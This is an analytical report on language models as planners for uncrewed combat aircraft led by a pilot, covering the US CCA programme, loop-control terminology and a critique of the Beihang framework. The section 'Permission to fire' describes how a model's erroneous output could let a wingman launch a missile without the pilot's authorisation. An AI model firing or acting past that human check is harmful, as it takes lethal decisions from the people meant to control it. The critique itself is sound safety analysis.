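# Language models as planners for uncrewed combat aircraft led by one human pilot: response time, human control and unexpected situations

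## One pilot and several uncrewed aircraft

In crewed-uncrewed teaming, crewed and uncrewed aircraft fly a mission together, and a person in a crewed aircraft gives the orders. In air combat that person is usually a fighter pilot. An uncrewed combat jet that flies with the fighter and takes the pilot's orders is called a wingman, after the pilot who flies beside a formation's leader and supports him. The United States Air Force calls its uncrewed wingmen collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), which is also the name of the programme that buys them. The Air Force placed its first production orders in June 2026.

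An uncrewed wingman needs software that turns an order such as "patrol that area" into flying. Some researchers and companies propose using a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for part of this work. The model would interpret the pilot's words and plan the aircraft's tasks. Whether this is a good idea depends on how fast the model responds, whether a person still decides on the use of force, and what the aircraft does when events do not fit the plan.

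### What a wingman is for

A wingman has nobody on board and costs less than a fighter, so a commander can risk it in places where he would hesitate to send a pilot. It can fly ahead to report what its sensors pick up, and carry missiles that the fighter has no room for. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, said the aim is to "extend reach, increase survivability, and generate the mass", meaning the numbers, that combat requires. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, which reported his remarks, lists strikes, reconnaissance and electronic jamming among the intended missions. The price is classified, but Helfrich said it meets or beats the goal of a third of the cost of an F-35, or roughly 30 million dollars. The Air Force is tailoring the first generation more narrowly, to carry air-to-air weapons,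 according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*.

Flying the second aircraft by remote control is impractical mainly because the fighter pilot is already busy flying one jet, managing its sensors, weighing threats and deciding about weapons. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* calls flying a drone by hand on top of that next to impossible. The radio link is another obstacle. Remote piloting needs an almost unbroken exchange of sensor pictures and control inputs, and any delay makes the flying worse. The F-22, which the Air Force has chosen as the first partner for its CCAs, operates under strict limits on radio emissions because a transmission can give away a stealthy aircraft. FlightGlobal notes that these limits have made full communication difficult even between F-22s and other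 crewed aircraft.

A short order places much less demand on the link than remote steering, and the wingman can keep carrying it out if the next message never arrives. So the pilot assigns tasks and software does the steering. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) repeats the Air Force's comparison of the pilot's role to that of a quarterback, the American football player who calls the play. The pilot gives up control over how the wingman carries out his orders, and most of the safety questions about these aircraft arise from this.

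### From the cockpit to the control surfaces

To order the wingman to patrol an area, the pilot uses the pilot-vehicle interface, which was a tablet in the F-22 flights of 2025 and early 2026. A data link carries the order to the wingman as a coded message. The sending and receiving systems must interpret the message in the same way, so the US government maintains a standard vocabulary, the Universal Command and Control Interface. Open Arsenal (2026), a public repository of government standards, holds version 2.5.

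On board the wingman, a mission planner turns the order into tasks: fly to the area, circle there, search with the sensors, and report any contact. An executor carries out each task by choosing the aircraft's heading, speed and height from moment to moment. Below the executor, flight-control software moves the control surfaces and throttle many times a second to keep the jet stable and within its structural limits. Reports travel back up the same path, and the pilot's display shows where the wingman is and what it is doing.

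*Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a U.S. Air Force briefing on its technical standards, divides the aircraft's software into two parts. The aircraft's manufacturer supplies "flight autonomy" for the primary flight functions, and a separate software company supplies "mission autonomy" for the tactical ones. *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, whose unit works out how to use the aircraft, describing mission autonomy as "essentially the pilot in the seat". The planner and the executor are both part of mission autonomy, and a language-model planner would be too.

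The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) separates mission software from safety-critical systems. The government owns the standard, and every CCA software supplier must comply with it. The separation lets suppliers update mission software "without impacting airworthiness", according to *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, the announcement with which the U.S. Air Force published the standard in 2026.

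Because flight control is separate from mission software, it can still keep the aircraft in the air if a language-model planner stalls or produces nonsense. But it cannot check whether a plan is sensible, so a wingman can fly a stable course to the wrong place. If new mission software does not require a new airworthiness review, some other process has to check that software's decisions.

### Language models and learned combat agents

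The term "AI pilot" covers at least two quite different kinds of software, though press reports tend to use it as if all AI pilots worked alike.

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which its developers have trained on enormous quantities of text. It estimates how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, given all the text so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the training text covers so many subjects and ways of speaking, the model can often turn an instruction that no engineer anticipated, such as "keep an eye on the northern approach, but stay out of that weather", into a list of tasks in a format that other software can read. But with this method, a longer answer takes longer to produce, two wordings of one order can lead to two different plans,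 and a wrong plan can read as smoothly as a right one.

A learned combat agent works with numbers rather than words. Many times a second, it takes in values such as its own speed and height and the relative position of another aircraft, and it outputs commands such as a desired turn rate or a throttle setting. Developers train it by reinforcement learning. The agent flies many simulated engagements, a scoring rule rewards good outcomes, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make actions that led to high scores more likely. The US Air Force has flown such agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16, and its VENOM project is preparing more F-16s for similar trials. Such an agent reacts fast and can be very good at situations covered in its training. However, it can accept only the kinds of orders its designers built inputs for, and its behaviour outside the range of its training is hard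 to predict.

The learned combat agent could serve as the executor layer and the language model as the planner layer. A designer could use both, with the model choosing a task and the agent flying it, or could write either layer as conventional software without machine learning.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* describes two of the competing products for the American wingmen, Sidekick from Collins Aerospace and Hivemind from Shield AI, as artificial intelligence software for flight control and management. That description could fit a learned agent, hand-written rules or a mixture of the two. Neither the Air Force nor the manufacturers mention a language model in their accounts of the CCA test flights, and the term "AI" does not necessarily mean one.

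### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe human control over such machines. The "loop" in each is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is *in* the loop if the machine must wait for their approval before it acts. A person is *on* the loop if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. A person is *out of* the loop if the machine acts and nobody can stop it.

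The Air Force keeps a human in the loop for weapon release, though it does not use the phrase. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A, a CCA prototype from Anduril, fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides on release. The F-22 pilot who commanded a drone in autumn 2025 can serve as an example of a human on the loop. According to New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history*, he supervised the aircraft without approving each of its actions, though the manufacturer's own release does not make this distinction. A pilot is out of the loop when the data link fails and the wingman continues with its last order or its fallback behaviour, which is what it does by default when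 it has no valid order. Tom's Hardware lists flight under interrupted communications among the things the Air Force still has to test.

The labels therefore apply to a particular action at a particular moment, and one wingman may pass through all of these conditions in a single sortie. In the announcement of the July firing, which reserves the decision to a human, Gen. Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's major weapon programmes, said the tests confirmed that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible, because a person can make the decision and software can then carry out the steps. How much the person decides depends on the parameters. If they limit the software to one aircraft and the next few seconds, giving approval is close to pulling a trigger. If they allow it to attack a type of target anywhere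 in a region for a quarter of an hour, the software chooses whom to shoot at and when. The Air Force did not publish the parameters of the July test.

### The American programme in late 2026

Two companies build the first CCAs. General Atomics first flew its YFQ-42A on 27 August 2025 from a ground control station, which the company presented as the cautious way to begin. Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew later that year and relied on its own software from the first take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril's CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. The Y marks a prototype. The production versions are called the FQ-42A and FQ-44A, so both forms appear in reports about the same aircraft.

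In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off during testing in California. General Atomics' aircraft stayed on the ground for about six weeks and resumed flying in May with a software fix. Helfrich told reporters that the crash had played no part in the choice of manufacturers.

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force gave both companies production contracts, and it aims to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. It bought the mission software separately. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six firms that may supply it: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also received money for the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The Air Force wants to choose one main supplier by summer 2027, about a year after ordering the aircraft,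 and will pay the full licence fee only if the software satisfies its users.

That order of events makes sense only if the programs are interchangeable, and the Air Force spent early 2026 trying to show that they are. Its *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports that Collins's software had begun flight tests on the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI's on Anduril's. According to the milestones on Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* page, a YFQ-44A then switched in mid-flight from Hivemind to Lattice, Anduril's own product. Interchangeable software is plainly useful for procurement, but two programs may carry out the same order differently, so a change of software may leave the pilot less able to predict what a wingman will do next.

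The longer-term target is 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, as part of an eventual fleet of about 1,000. Airforce Technology also reports that the service has asked for 996.5 million dollars for CCA procurement in fiscal 2027 and another 150 million towards purchases in 2028. If the June contracts yield little more than their 150 aircraft by 2030, output would have to rise very steeply to reach 500 two years later. New Atlas reports a plan for 1,000 CCAs to accompany 500 crewed fighters, so each pilot would lead two wingmen on average.

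### What F-22 pilots have ordered so far

F-22 pilots commanded an uncrewed jet in tests in autumn 2025, February 2026 and October 2026. Reports give different dates for the first test. The most reliable is 21 October 2025, which comes from the jet's manufacturer, General Atomics, in *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025). The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Test* (2025) gives the same date and explains that the companies announced the flight only on 17 November. Defense Daily's *F-22 Controls Unmanned General Atomics MQ-20 Drone In Industry Demo* gives 31 October, AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) gives November, and New Atlas gives 19 November. A Lockheed Martin press release (2025) is also dated 19 November, but it does not say when the flight took place or name the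 drone. It very probably describes the same flight, because FlightGlobal's report on the October flight carries nearly the same quotation from the same Lockheed manager.

The uncrewed jet in that flight was an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics aircraft that often stands in for a CCA. It flew with the F-22 over the Nevada Test and Training Range. The pilot used a tablet, and an add-on computer in the F-22 let outside software run alongside the fighter's own systems. Lockheed Martin describes the orders only as "a specific mission profile". The companies were mainly showing that their radios, data links and cockpit interface worked together, and the flight is weak evidence about what, if anything, the drone's software decided on its own.

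The test that Autonodyne dates to 13 February 2026 produced a fuller list of orders. From an F-22, the pilot used Autonodyne's tablet software, Bashi, to tell an MQ-20 to perform tactical manoeuvres, change its waypoints and fly a combat air patrol, which means guarding a stretch of sky by circling in it. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* adds "airborne threat engagement tasks". The company's president also praised the software's ability to make "independent decisions" using onboard sensors, but gave no example. These orders look like entries on a menu. A pilot who taps "patrol" and marks an area on a map leaves very little for a language model to interpret, so a language-model planner would have to handle requests that the menu lacks to be useful. In May, General Atomics announced a later, similar flight with an F-35.

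In October 2026 an F-22 pilot commanded an actual CCA, a single YFQ-44A, by giving it high-level directives. According to the Air Force, the onboard software interpreted these and carried them out in real time. ExecutiveGov reported that the flight included "dynamic flight maneuvers and simulated combat tasks", but the Air Force did not disclose which ones. Airforce Technology points out that the Air Force also gave no details of the autonomy software, and the aircraft type does not identify it because the YFQ-44A has flown with both Hivemind and Lattice. "Interpreted" could therefore mean anything from looking up a menu entry to something much more flexible. The published accounts also do not say how fast "real time" was, how many orders the pilot gave, or whether the aircraft failed to carry out any of them.

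None of these pilots led several aircraft. The closest example is a US Navy demonstration that NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, reported in January. Two real BQM-177A target drones, flying under Hivemind, took direction from a virtual F/A-18 acting as mission lead, defended their patrol areas and responded when two simulated adversaries tried to enter. Because the lead was virtual, no one had to command the two drones while also flying a fighter.

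### Australia, Europe and China

Australia's wingman is the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed there with the Royal Australian Air Force. In July 2026 a test squadron took the F-15EX, a two-seat American fighter, to Kadena in Japan, partly to try out teaming with an MQ-28, according to a U.S. Air Force list of CCA announcements.

The Netherlands has joined the American effort under an April 2026 agreement to acquire prototype CCAs. Sweden's Saab is developing AI agents for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. According to Shephard Media's *June drone digest*, Saab hoped in the summer of 2026 that they would be in operational use within months. The term "agent" is as vague as "AI pilot" in the American reports, and it does not show that Saab uses a language model.

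There is less public information about China. Tom's Hardware mentions Chinese and Swedish experiments in which one operator directs several drones, and contrasts their emphasis on ground operations with the American emphasis on air power. That contrast is too simple for China, at least, since large uncrewed combat jets appeared in the military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Their appearance in a parade does not show who gives them orders in flight or how much their software decides.

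## How a language model turns a pilot's order into flight: the Beihang design

The most detailed published design for putting a language model between one pilot and several wingmen comes from China. *Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the pilot gives an order in his own words and a language model on each wingman picks the task that best fits the order. Five of the six authors work at Beihang University in Beijing, and the sixth works at AVIC Chengdu, a Chinese fighter manufacturer. They presented the paper at an aeronautics congress in Florence in September 2024. The aircraft flew only in simulation.

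Shi and colleagues start from the problem of the overloaded pilot. They consider ground control stations inadequate for a fast-changing fight, and adding a second seat for a drone operator would make the fighter larger, heavier and less agile. That leaves the pilot to command the drones while flying. They want him to be able to use "non-standard natural language" instead of menu-like orders such as those the F-22 pilots gave, so that he doesn't have to remember the designers' name for each task.

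Each wingman carries two programs, a mission manager and an executor. The mission manager contains the language model, a queue of orders and a record of what the aircraft is doing. The executor contains the behaviour library, a set of checks for important events, and the controllers that fly the aircraft. The pilot sees the wingmen's status and radar contacts over the data link, decides what each aircraft should do, and sends the orders.

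### Two questions and two numbers

Shi and colleagues give the example order "Aircraft 1 search for targets in the direction of 30 degrees". A wingman that receives it must first check whether the order is addressed to it. Its software inserts the aircraft's own number and the quoted order into a fixed question about whether this aircraft needs to carry out the order. The question ends with "!!! Only return numbers !!!", and the permitted answers are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model should return 1 on Aircraft 1 and 0 on Aircraft 2, where the process then stops.

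It is odd to use a language model for this, because a data-link message can carry an address that ordinary code can compare with the aircraft's number. A model could be useful for looser forms of address, such as "whichever of you is closer", but the question contains only the aircraft's number, not its position, so the model would have no basis for an answer.

If the answer is 1, the software removes the address and prompts the model a second time, to choose the task in a numbered list that best matches "search for targets in the direction of 30 degrees". The list comes from the behaviour library, which engineers load before take-off and can change to suit the aircraft type and the mission. The model must again return only a number, which a small program uses to look up the task.

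The library for the air-combat test has eight entries. The last column shows what the wingman does after each task if the pilot has ordered nothing else.

| Task | What can start it | Default next task |
|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation with the crewed fighter | An order, or the default after flying away from a target | None |
| Fly away from a target | An order | Formation flying |
| Search in a given direction | An order, or the default after guiding a missile | Missile launch |
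| Launch a missile at a target | An order, or the default after a search | Missile guidance |
| Guide its own missile | An order, or the default after a launch | Search |
| Take over guidance of a friendly aircraft's missile | An order | Search |
| Respond to a missile warning | Automatic trigger | The interrupted task |
| Avoid a collision with a friendly aircraft | Automatic trigger | The interrupted task |

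The numbers-only rule makes the design a good deal safer because the model cannot invent a manoeuvre or send a command to the control surfaces. It can still pick the wrong task or accept an order meant for another aircraft, but engineers wrote every task on the list and could examine it beforehand. *PEACE* (2026), a later planner-executor design for drones, also uses a fixed set of actions that people can inspect, and argues that this is the right compromise between flexibility and verification in safety-critical aircraft.

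The rule also discards information. Because the model can answer only with a number, it cannot express doubt or ask the pilot what he meant. The list has no "none of these" option, so even an order with no counterpart in the library, such as "patrol that area", produces a task. The answer also omits the 30 degrees. The library entry reads "Search for targets in the X direction", but Shi and colleagues do not describe how X is replaced with 30. Ordinary code could probably extract the angle from a sentence as regular as this one. It would have more trouble with "a bit right of the coastline", the kind of wording that would justify using a language model in the first place. In *AerialClaw* (2026), an open-source framework for drones, the model returns a structured record with the name of a skill and its arguments, and the software checks the record before the drone acts on it. This record is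 longer than a single number, but it can include the direction.

### What the pilot still decides

In Shi and colleagues' paper, only the crewed aircraft can allocate targets, plan manoeuvres and confirm an attack. The reason it gives is that uncrewed aircraft "cannot independently analyze and understand task requirements". Their summary for the congress programme mentions "task planning" among the language model's jobs, which could easily be misread as including those decisions.

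The pilot makes the plan. He decides that one wingman should search to the left and the other to the right, and turns this into two orders. The model matches each order to a task, but it does not divide the mission into tasks or assign aircraft to targets. It could not usefully flag a problem with an order either, because the matching question contains nothing about the aircraft's fuel, weapons or surroundings. The model has a much larger job in *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, by Zou, Ding and colleagues, where it works on courses of action for a whole swarm.

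### From the task to the control surfaces

The search task has four subtasks: turning in the right direction, climbing to 8,000 metres, switching on the radar, and flying level until the wingman finds a new target. For each subtask, a decision module in the executor picks an action, and three layers of controllers carry it out. The top layer selects a basic manoeuvre and its target height, speed and attitude. The middle layer calculates the roll angle, speed and load on the aircraft that the manoeuvre requires. The bottom layer moves the control surfaces and the throttle. It uses PID control, a standard engineering method that sets each correction according to the size of the error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change.

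These controllers are conventional, and engineers can test them without a language model. But they carry out whatever the library contains, including its mistakes. In the published table, the first subtask of a search is to turn towards the crewed aircraft. This is almost certainly a mistake for "turn in the ordered direction", since the wingmen in the experiment spread out as the pilot ordered. The same mistake in a real library would send the aircraft the wrong way even if the model had understood the order.

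### The queue, the defaults and the interruptions

The wingman carries out orders from a queue, oldest first. When the queue is empty, the wingman moves on to the default next task. These defaults are therefore part of its fallback behaviour and deserve more attention than Shi and colleagues give them.

By default, a missile launch follows a search, guidance follows the launch, and another search follows guidance. A wingman that received one search order and nothing more would repeat this cycle, waiting for the pilot only when it asked for permission to fire. Formation flying would be a more cautious default after a search, but in this library it follows only the task of flying away from a target. According to the rest of the paper, the pilot allocates targets, so it is also unclear how the software would choose one for a launch that nobody had ordered.

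The paper also leaves unclear whether a new order interrupts the current task, which pilots would need to know. In a strict queue, an order to turn back would wait until the current task had ended, which could be too late. But the abstract suggests that a task continues only until it is complete or a new order arrives. In the experiment, too, the wingmen seem to have dropped a default task when the pilot sent a new order.

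Two behaviours bypass the queue and the language model. The wingman interrupts its task to respond immediately if it detects an approaching missile or comes within 1,000 metres of a friendly aircraft. When the danger has passed, it resumes the task without any action by the pilot. Shi and colleagues justify the bypass by safety and the need to react quickly. This is the most convincing division of labour in the design, because a simple measurement can trigger each response, and consulting a language model could only delay it. However, they do not say which behaviour takes priority, so it is uncertain what happens when evading a missile would bring the wingman too close to the fighter.

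### Permission to fire

The design has an authorisation step before high-risk actions. Shi and colleagues name two such actions, weapon launch and low-altitude dives. The launch task has four subtasks. The third is the request to the pilot, by which time the wingman has turned towards the target and is tracking it by radar. The fourth is the launch itself, which begins after the pilot agrees.

This design may allow a launch when the pilot has refused permission or has not answered. The language model judges whether a subtask has ended, and the third subtask ends when the pilot has granted permission. If the software treats this subtask like the others, it sends the model a description of the pilot's response and proceeds to the launch if the model returns 1, even if that output is wrong.

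Shi and colleagues may have intended a separate safeguard. The executor registers each launch command as an event, and the mission manager has to obtain permission for high-risk events. But they do not describe ordinary code that would block a launch without permission, whatever the model returned, and a real aircraft would need this. They also list no condition for ending the third subtask if the pilot refuses permission, so the wingman would apparently stay in it, tracking the target, until the pilot gave it another order.

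### Asking a language model whether 3,000 is less than 100

The same method applies to routine subtasks such as the climb. In the worked example, Aircraft 1 is at 5,000 metres and has to reach 8,000. The software gives the model both heights, the difference of 3,000 metres, and the rule that the climb ends when the difference is less than 100 metres. The model returns 1 to end the climb or 0 to continue it. Because the software does the subtraction, the model only has to compare 3,000 with 100.

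A line of ordinary code could do this almost instantly and give the same answer every time. The executor already uses such code to warn of low altitude when the aircraft is less than 2,000 metres above the ground, and to detect a new target by comparing the current number of radar contacts with the previous one.

Shi and colleagues do not explain why they gave the model this job. They may have done it for convenience, since the library stores each end condition as a phrase, and an engineer could add a task by describing it in words instead of programming a test. The benefit is small, however, because someone still has to write the code that measures the difference in height and reports it to the model, and adding a test to that code is easy.

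The model is unlikely to answer any one of these questions wrongly. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found that language models compared numbers with 100 per cent accuracy when both were in the same notation. When the notation was mixed, as in 5.7 × 10² against 580, small open models were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, and the larger GPT-4.1 was right 94 per cent. The Beihang questions are the easy kind because they give all heights in plain metres.

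Real questions contain more than two numbers, though. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) reviews experiments in which irrelevant numbers in a word problem lowered some models' performance by up to 65 per cent. The question about the climb contains five numbers, and the model needs two of them. The danger may be slight, since those word problems were harder than a comparison of heights and neither paper tested the model that the Beihang group used. Letting a model reason longer does not reliably help. When Ni switched Gemini 3 from minimal to high reasoning, its accuracy rose from 63.4 to 85.0 per cent on numbers of unfamiliar length but fell from 92.5 to 86.4 per cent on numbers of ordinary length. The high setting also used about 21 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

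Even a small error rate matters because the software repeatedly queries the model about whether a subtask has ended. Shi and colleagues do not state how often it does this. Suppose it sends one query a second during a two-minute climb, and the model answers correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 120 queries would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11 per cent. This figure is only a rough guide, because successive queries are nearly identical and their errors would not be independent. A single false 1 would end the climb, and the wingman would start its search from the wrong height. The pilot would see only a routine notice that the subtask had changed.

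Another objection to the Beihang design is delay. The design limits the language model to a fixed library, as *PEACE* recommends, but calls the model again to check whether the aircraft has finished climbing. *PEACE* criticises drone designs that call the model again at every step, because each call adds the model's response time to the control path.

Another group at Beihang uses a language model in a way that would avoid the problem. For combat simulations, Liu, Li and colleagues have the model turn descriptions of how a formation behaves into formal state machines, which are explicit lists of states and the conditions for moving between them. A model could help write the end conditions in the same way before take-off. An engineer could check that the climb ends when the error is below 100 metres, and the aircraft could then apply the rule on its own.

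### One simulated engagement

In the experiment, a crewed fighter led two wingmen against two crewed opponents, whose simulated pilots followed fixed rules. All five aircraft used an F-16 flight model, but the wingmen had a lower top speed. The language model was Spark 3.5 Max, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company iFLYTEK. Each wingman had its own chat session. The model was set to always choose the most probable next token, so the same question should nearly always have produced the same answer.

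The design puts a language model on board each wingman, but in the experiment Shi and colleagues used an API, a connection through which a program sends questions to a model on another computer. They explain that training and deploying a language model is expensive. They also call Spark open-source, while iFLYTEK (2024) described version 3.5 as "open-access", which does not necessarily mean that anyone can download it and install it in an aircraft. When iFLYTEK unveiled that version in January 2024, it claimed that the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in language understanding and mathematics, but TechNode's *iFlytek claims the latest version of its AI model is as powerful* (2024) pointed out that the company did not specify its criteria. It had launched version 4.0 by the end of June, according to Ma's *iFlytek unveils upgraded LLM that 'outperforms GPT-4 Turbo'* (2024). The tested model was therefore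 out of date before the congress opened. A current one would probably match orders to eight tasks at least as well, but it would not fix the experiment's other weaknesses.

Shi and colleagues describe one engagement. The pilot sends the wingmen to search on either side of him, then orders each to launch a missile at a different opponent. The wingmen ask for permission, and he grants it. Later he has them take over guiding missiles he fired himself, so that he can turn away. Missiles hit both opponents, and the wingmen go back to searching.

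The language model received eight orders, four for each wingman, of only three kinds. Their wording was very close to the library's because the format for the orders included the library's description of the task. For example, the model had to match "Aircraft 1 to launch missile at Target 1" with "Launch missiles towards target X". A program that looked for the words "search", "launch" and "take over" could have sorted all eight orders. The experiment therefore did not test the model's ability to understand a pilot who does not use the expected words, which is the main reason for using a language model.

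It tested the authorisation step just as lightly. The pilot approved two launches that he had ordered shortly before. He never refused a launch, and no wingman requested authorisation to attack a target that he had not chosen.

The victory is also little evidence of the language model's contribution. The simulated wingmen were very hard to detect from the front, and at the decisive stage the opponents' radar had found only the crewed fighter. Two attackers that the enemy cannot see are a large advantage, whatever software interprets their orders. Measuring the language model's contribution would require flying the same scenario with a menu or a keyword program in its place, and Shi and colleagues report no such comparison. They also report no repeated trials, although the random starting distances between the pilot's aircraft would have made it easy to produce many versions of the scenario.

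A search-and-rescue study from another Chinese university shows that a single success can mislead. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), ten operators directed three simulated drones in ten scenarios with each of four systems, for 400 trials in total. A language model without special preparation completed the mission in 11 per cent of its 100 trials. With background knowledge and worked examples it succeeded in 62 per cent, and when an operator could also review and correct the plan, in 94 per cent. An account of any one of the unprepared model's 11 successes would have made it look reliable. The Beihang system may well succeed more often than that model, because matching an order to a list is easier than the drones' task, but one narrated engagement cannot show how reliable it is.

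### The claims of prompt response and lower workload

Shi and colleagues conclude that the mission manager responded "promptly, stably, and reliably" to the pilot's orders. They give no response times, and the simulation could not have shown whether a response was prompt, because it paused while the pilot typed. They also state that they ignored the effect of the language model's reasoning time on the combat. A model that took a minute to answer would therefore have produced the same engagement as one that took a tenth of a second, although in real flight the two sides would close by several hundred metres every second. The simulated data link also had no delay, no lost messages and no limit on the amount of data.

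Shi and colleagues claim in the abstract that the framework is "effectively reducing the decision-making and operational burdens on pilots", but no measurement supports this. They do not mention any pilots as test subjects, and whoever gave the orders did not have to fly. That person controlled the crewed fighter by typing codes such as [2,0,1], whose numbers select a manoeuvre, a weapon command and a radar command, in that order. The battle was paused for each decision, so there was no time limit. A real pilot would have to find the words while flying the fighter and noticing the icons and flashing text with which the wingmen report new targets, equipment faults and every change of subtask. Spoken orders might still be less work than a tablet, but this is a guess.

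Ji and colleagues measured workload with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was. On a scale from 0 to 100, operators' ratings averaged 71.2 when they wrote the drones' program by hand and 28.3 when they used the complete language-model system. A fighter pilot could not expect a similar gain, because writing code is much more laborious than tapping a cockpit menu. With the unprepared language model, the average was 68.5. The model took over the programming but failed so often that operators found using it almost as demanding as programming by hand.

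## How much is left to the language model: from interpreting orders to planning the mission

The Beihang design uses its language model only to match the pilot's orders to tasks. Some designs give the model even less to do, and others give it much more. In one American test, a large model planned the mission and passed the work to smaller models, and a drone destroyed a truck.

### A scale made for civil drones

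In *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, Yuan, Deng and colleagues, most of them at Purdue University, rank drone systems by how much of the work a language model does. At each higher level, the model takes over something that other software did at the level below.

| Level | What the language model produces | What other software still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parser | The start, destination and stops named in the order | Plans the route, the path and the manoeuvres |
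| 2. Route planner | The sequence of places to visit | Plans the path and the manoeuvres |
| 3. Path planner | The waypoints between those places, with heights | Plans take-off, landing and circling patterns |
| 4. Executor | A complete trajectory that the aircraft can fly | Flies the trajectory |
| 5. Autopilot | Decisions throughout the flight, with no further human input | Moves the control surfaces |

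(The "executor" on Level 4 is a language model, unlike a wingman's executor.)

Yuan and colleagues place their system on Level 1 because they consider current models too limited for safety-critical flying. In one example, a pilot asks for a search for forest fires within five kilometres of Purdue's airport. The pilot doesn't say how many drones to use, so the system assumes one. When the pilot corrects this to five, a conventional program divides the search into five routes. The model can extract only the kinds of information that engineers listed beforehand, so if a pilot adds that a delivery of medicine is urgent, the route stays the same.

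Other research is higher up the scale. The AI that MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing to plan drone flights for search and rescue belongs around the middle. *The Large Language Model Pilot*, by Lovaco, Munjulury and Krus, is at the top because it explores using a language model as the pilot in flight simulations.

The scale fits combat aircraft badly because it ranks models by how much they control the flight path. The path is most of a delivery drone's mission, but in air combat the gravest decisions are which aircraft attacks which target and whether it may fire. The scale has no level for a model that makes both decisions but leaves every turn and climb to conventional software. A Level 4 model that flies a mapping drone around an empty valley controls more of the flying but can do much less harm.

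The scale also treats human control too simply. A safety pilot watches the aircraft on Levels 1 to 4 but not on Level 5, whereas a combat aircraft could have or lack an authorisation step on any level. The obstacles that Yuan and colleagues consider are mostly weather, terrain and airspace rules, which do not change to defeat the plan as an opponent would. For a wingman, it is therefore better to judge separately how much of the plan the model writes and which decisions about force it makes without a person.

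### MATE: a model that only answers questions

A Brazilian tool called MATE sits below Level 1 because it sends no orders to any aircraft. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, Dantas (2026) describes building it to answer pilots' questions from tactical manuals. MATE splits a manual into overlapping passages, finds the five closest in meaning to the question, and gives them to a language model along with the question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model writes an answer, and the pilot decides what to do with it. MATE runs entirely on a local computer without an internet connection.

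Three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots, with an average of 933 flight hours, rated the answers that three freely downloadable models gave to five questions from one chapter of a published manual. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models averaged 4.00, 4.13 and 4.40. The best and worst models differ by a total of six points over 15 ratings each, which is too little to choose between them, and Dantas calls the results exploratory.

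The most informative result is the poor score of 3 that every pilot gave every model on a question about the weaknesses of an older formation doctrine. Because all three models had received the same passages, Dantas suspects the search step rather than the models. His software passes on at most 4,000 characters, enough for only about three of the five passages in full, and a better language model would not solve this problem.

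The pilots also rated the response time 5 out of 5, but they were comparing it with looking up the passage by hand. They did not use MATE while flying, and Dantas had switched off its voice input, which he considers too heavy for routine use in flight.

### Starsage: no evidence of a language model

Starsage, software from the American company Raft, gives pilots information instead of taking orders from them. It does part of the work of an air battle manager, the person who monitors sensor data and tells fighter pilots where to fly. According to Fox News' *DOD tests AI battle manager 'Starsage' in live fighter jet training mission*, pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s took direction from it during a military exercise in August 2025.

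Starsage compared the pilots' reports with a simulated sensor feed and the day's mission orders, and announced that enough aircraft were airborne. Later, when pilots asked about threats, it reported one group of five enemy aircraft. In the examples Fox News gives, Starsage reports information but never tells a pilot where to go. A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and the pilots could ask to speak to a human instead.

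Raft's own publications do not establish that Starsage uses a language model. In its announcement of a separate demonstration in Las Vegas, Raft mentions language models only as part of a companion product, the AI Mission System, and calls Starsage the "decision engine". Its account of an earlier exercise refers to decision support driven by machine learning, which covers many techniques. Raft's product page, *Automated, Voice-Assisted Battle Management*, lists speech recognition and translation, neither of which requires a general-purpose language model. Raft does call Starsage "agentic AI", which often means a language model that uses other programs, but companies apply the term loosely.

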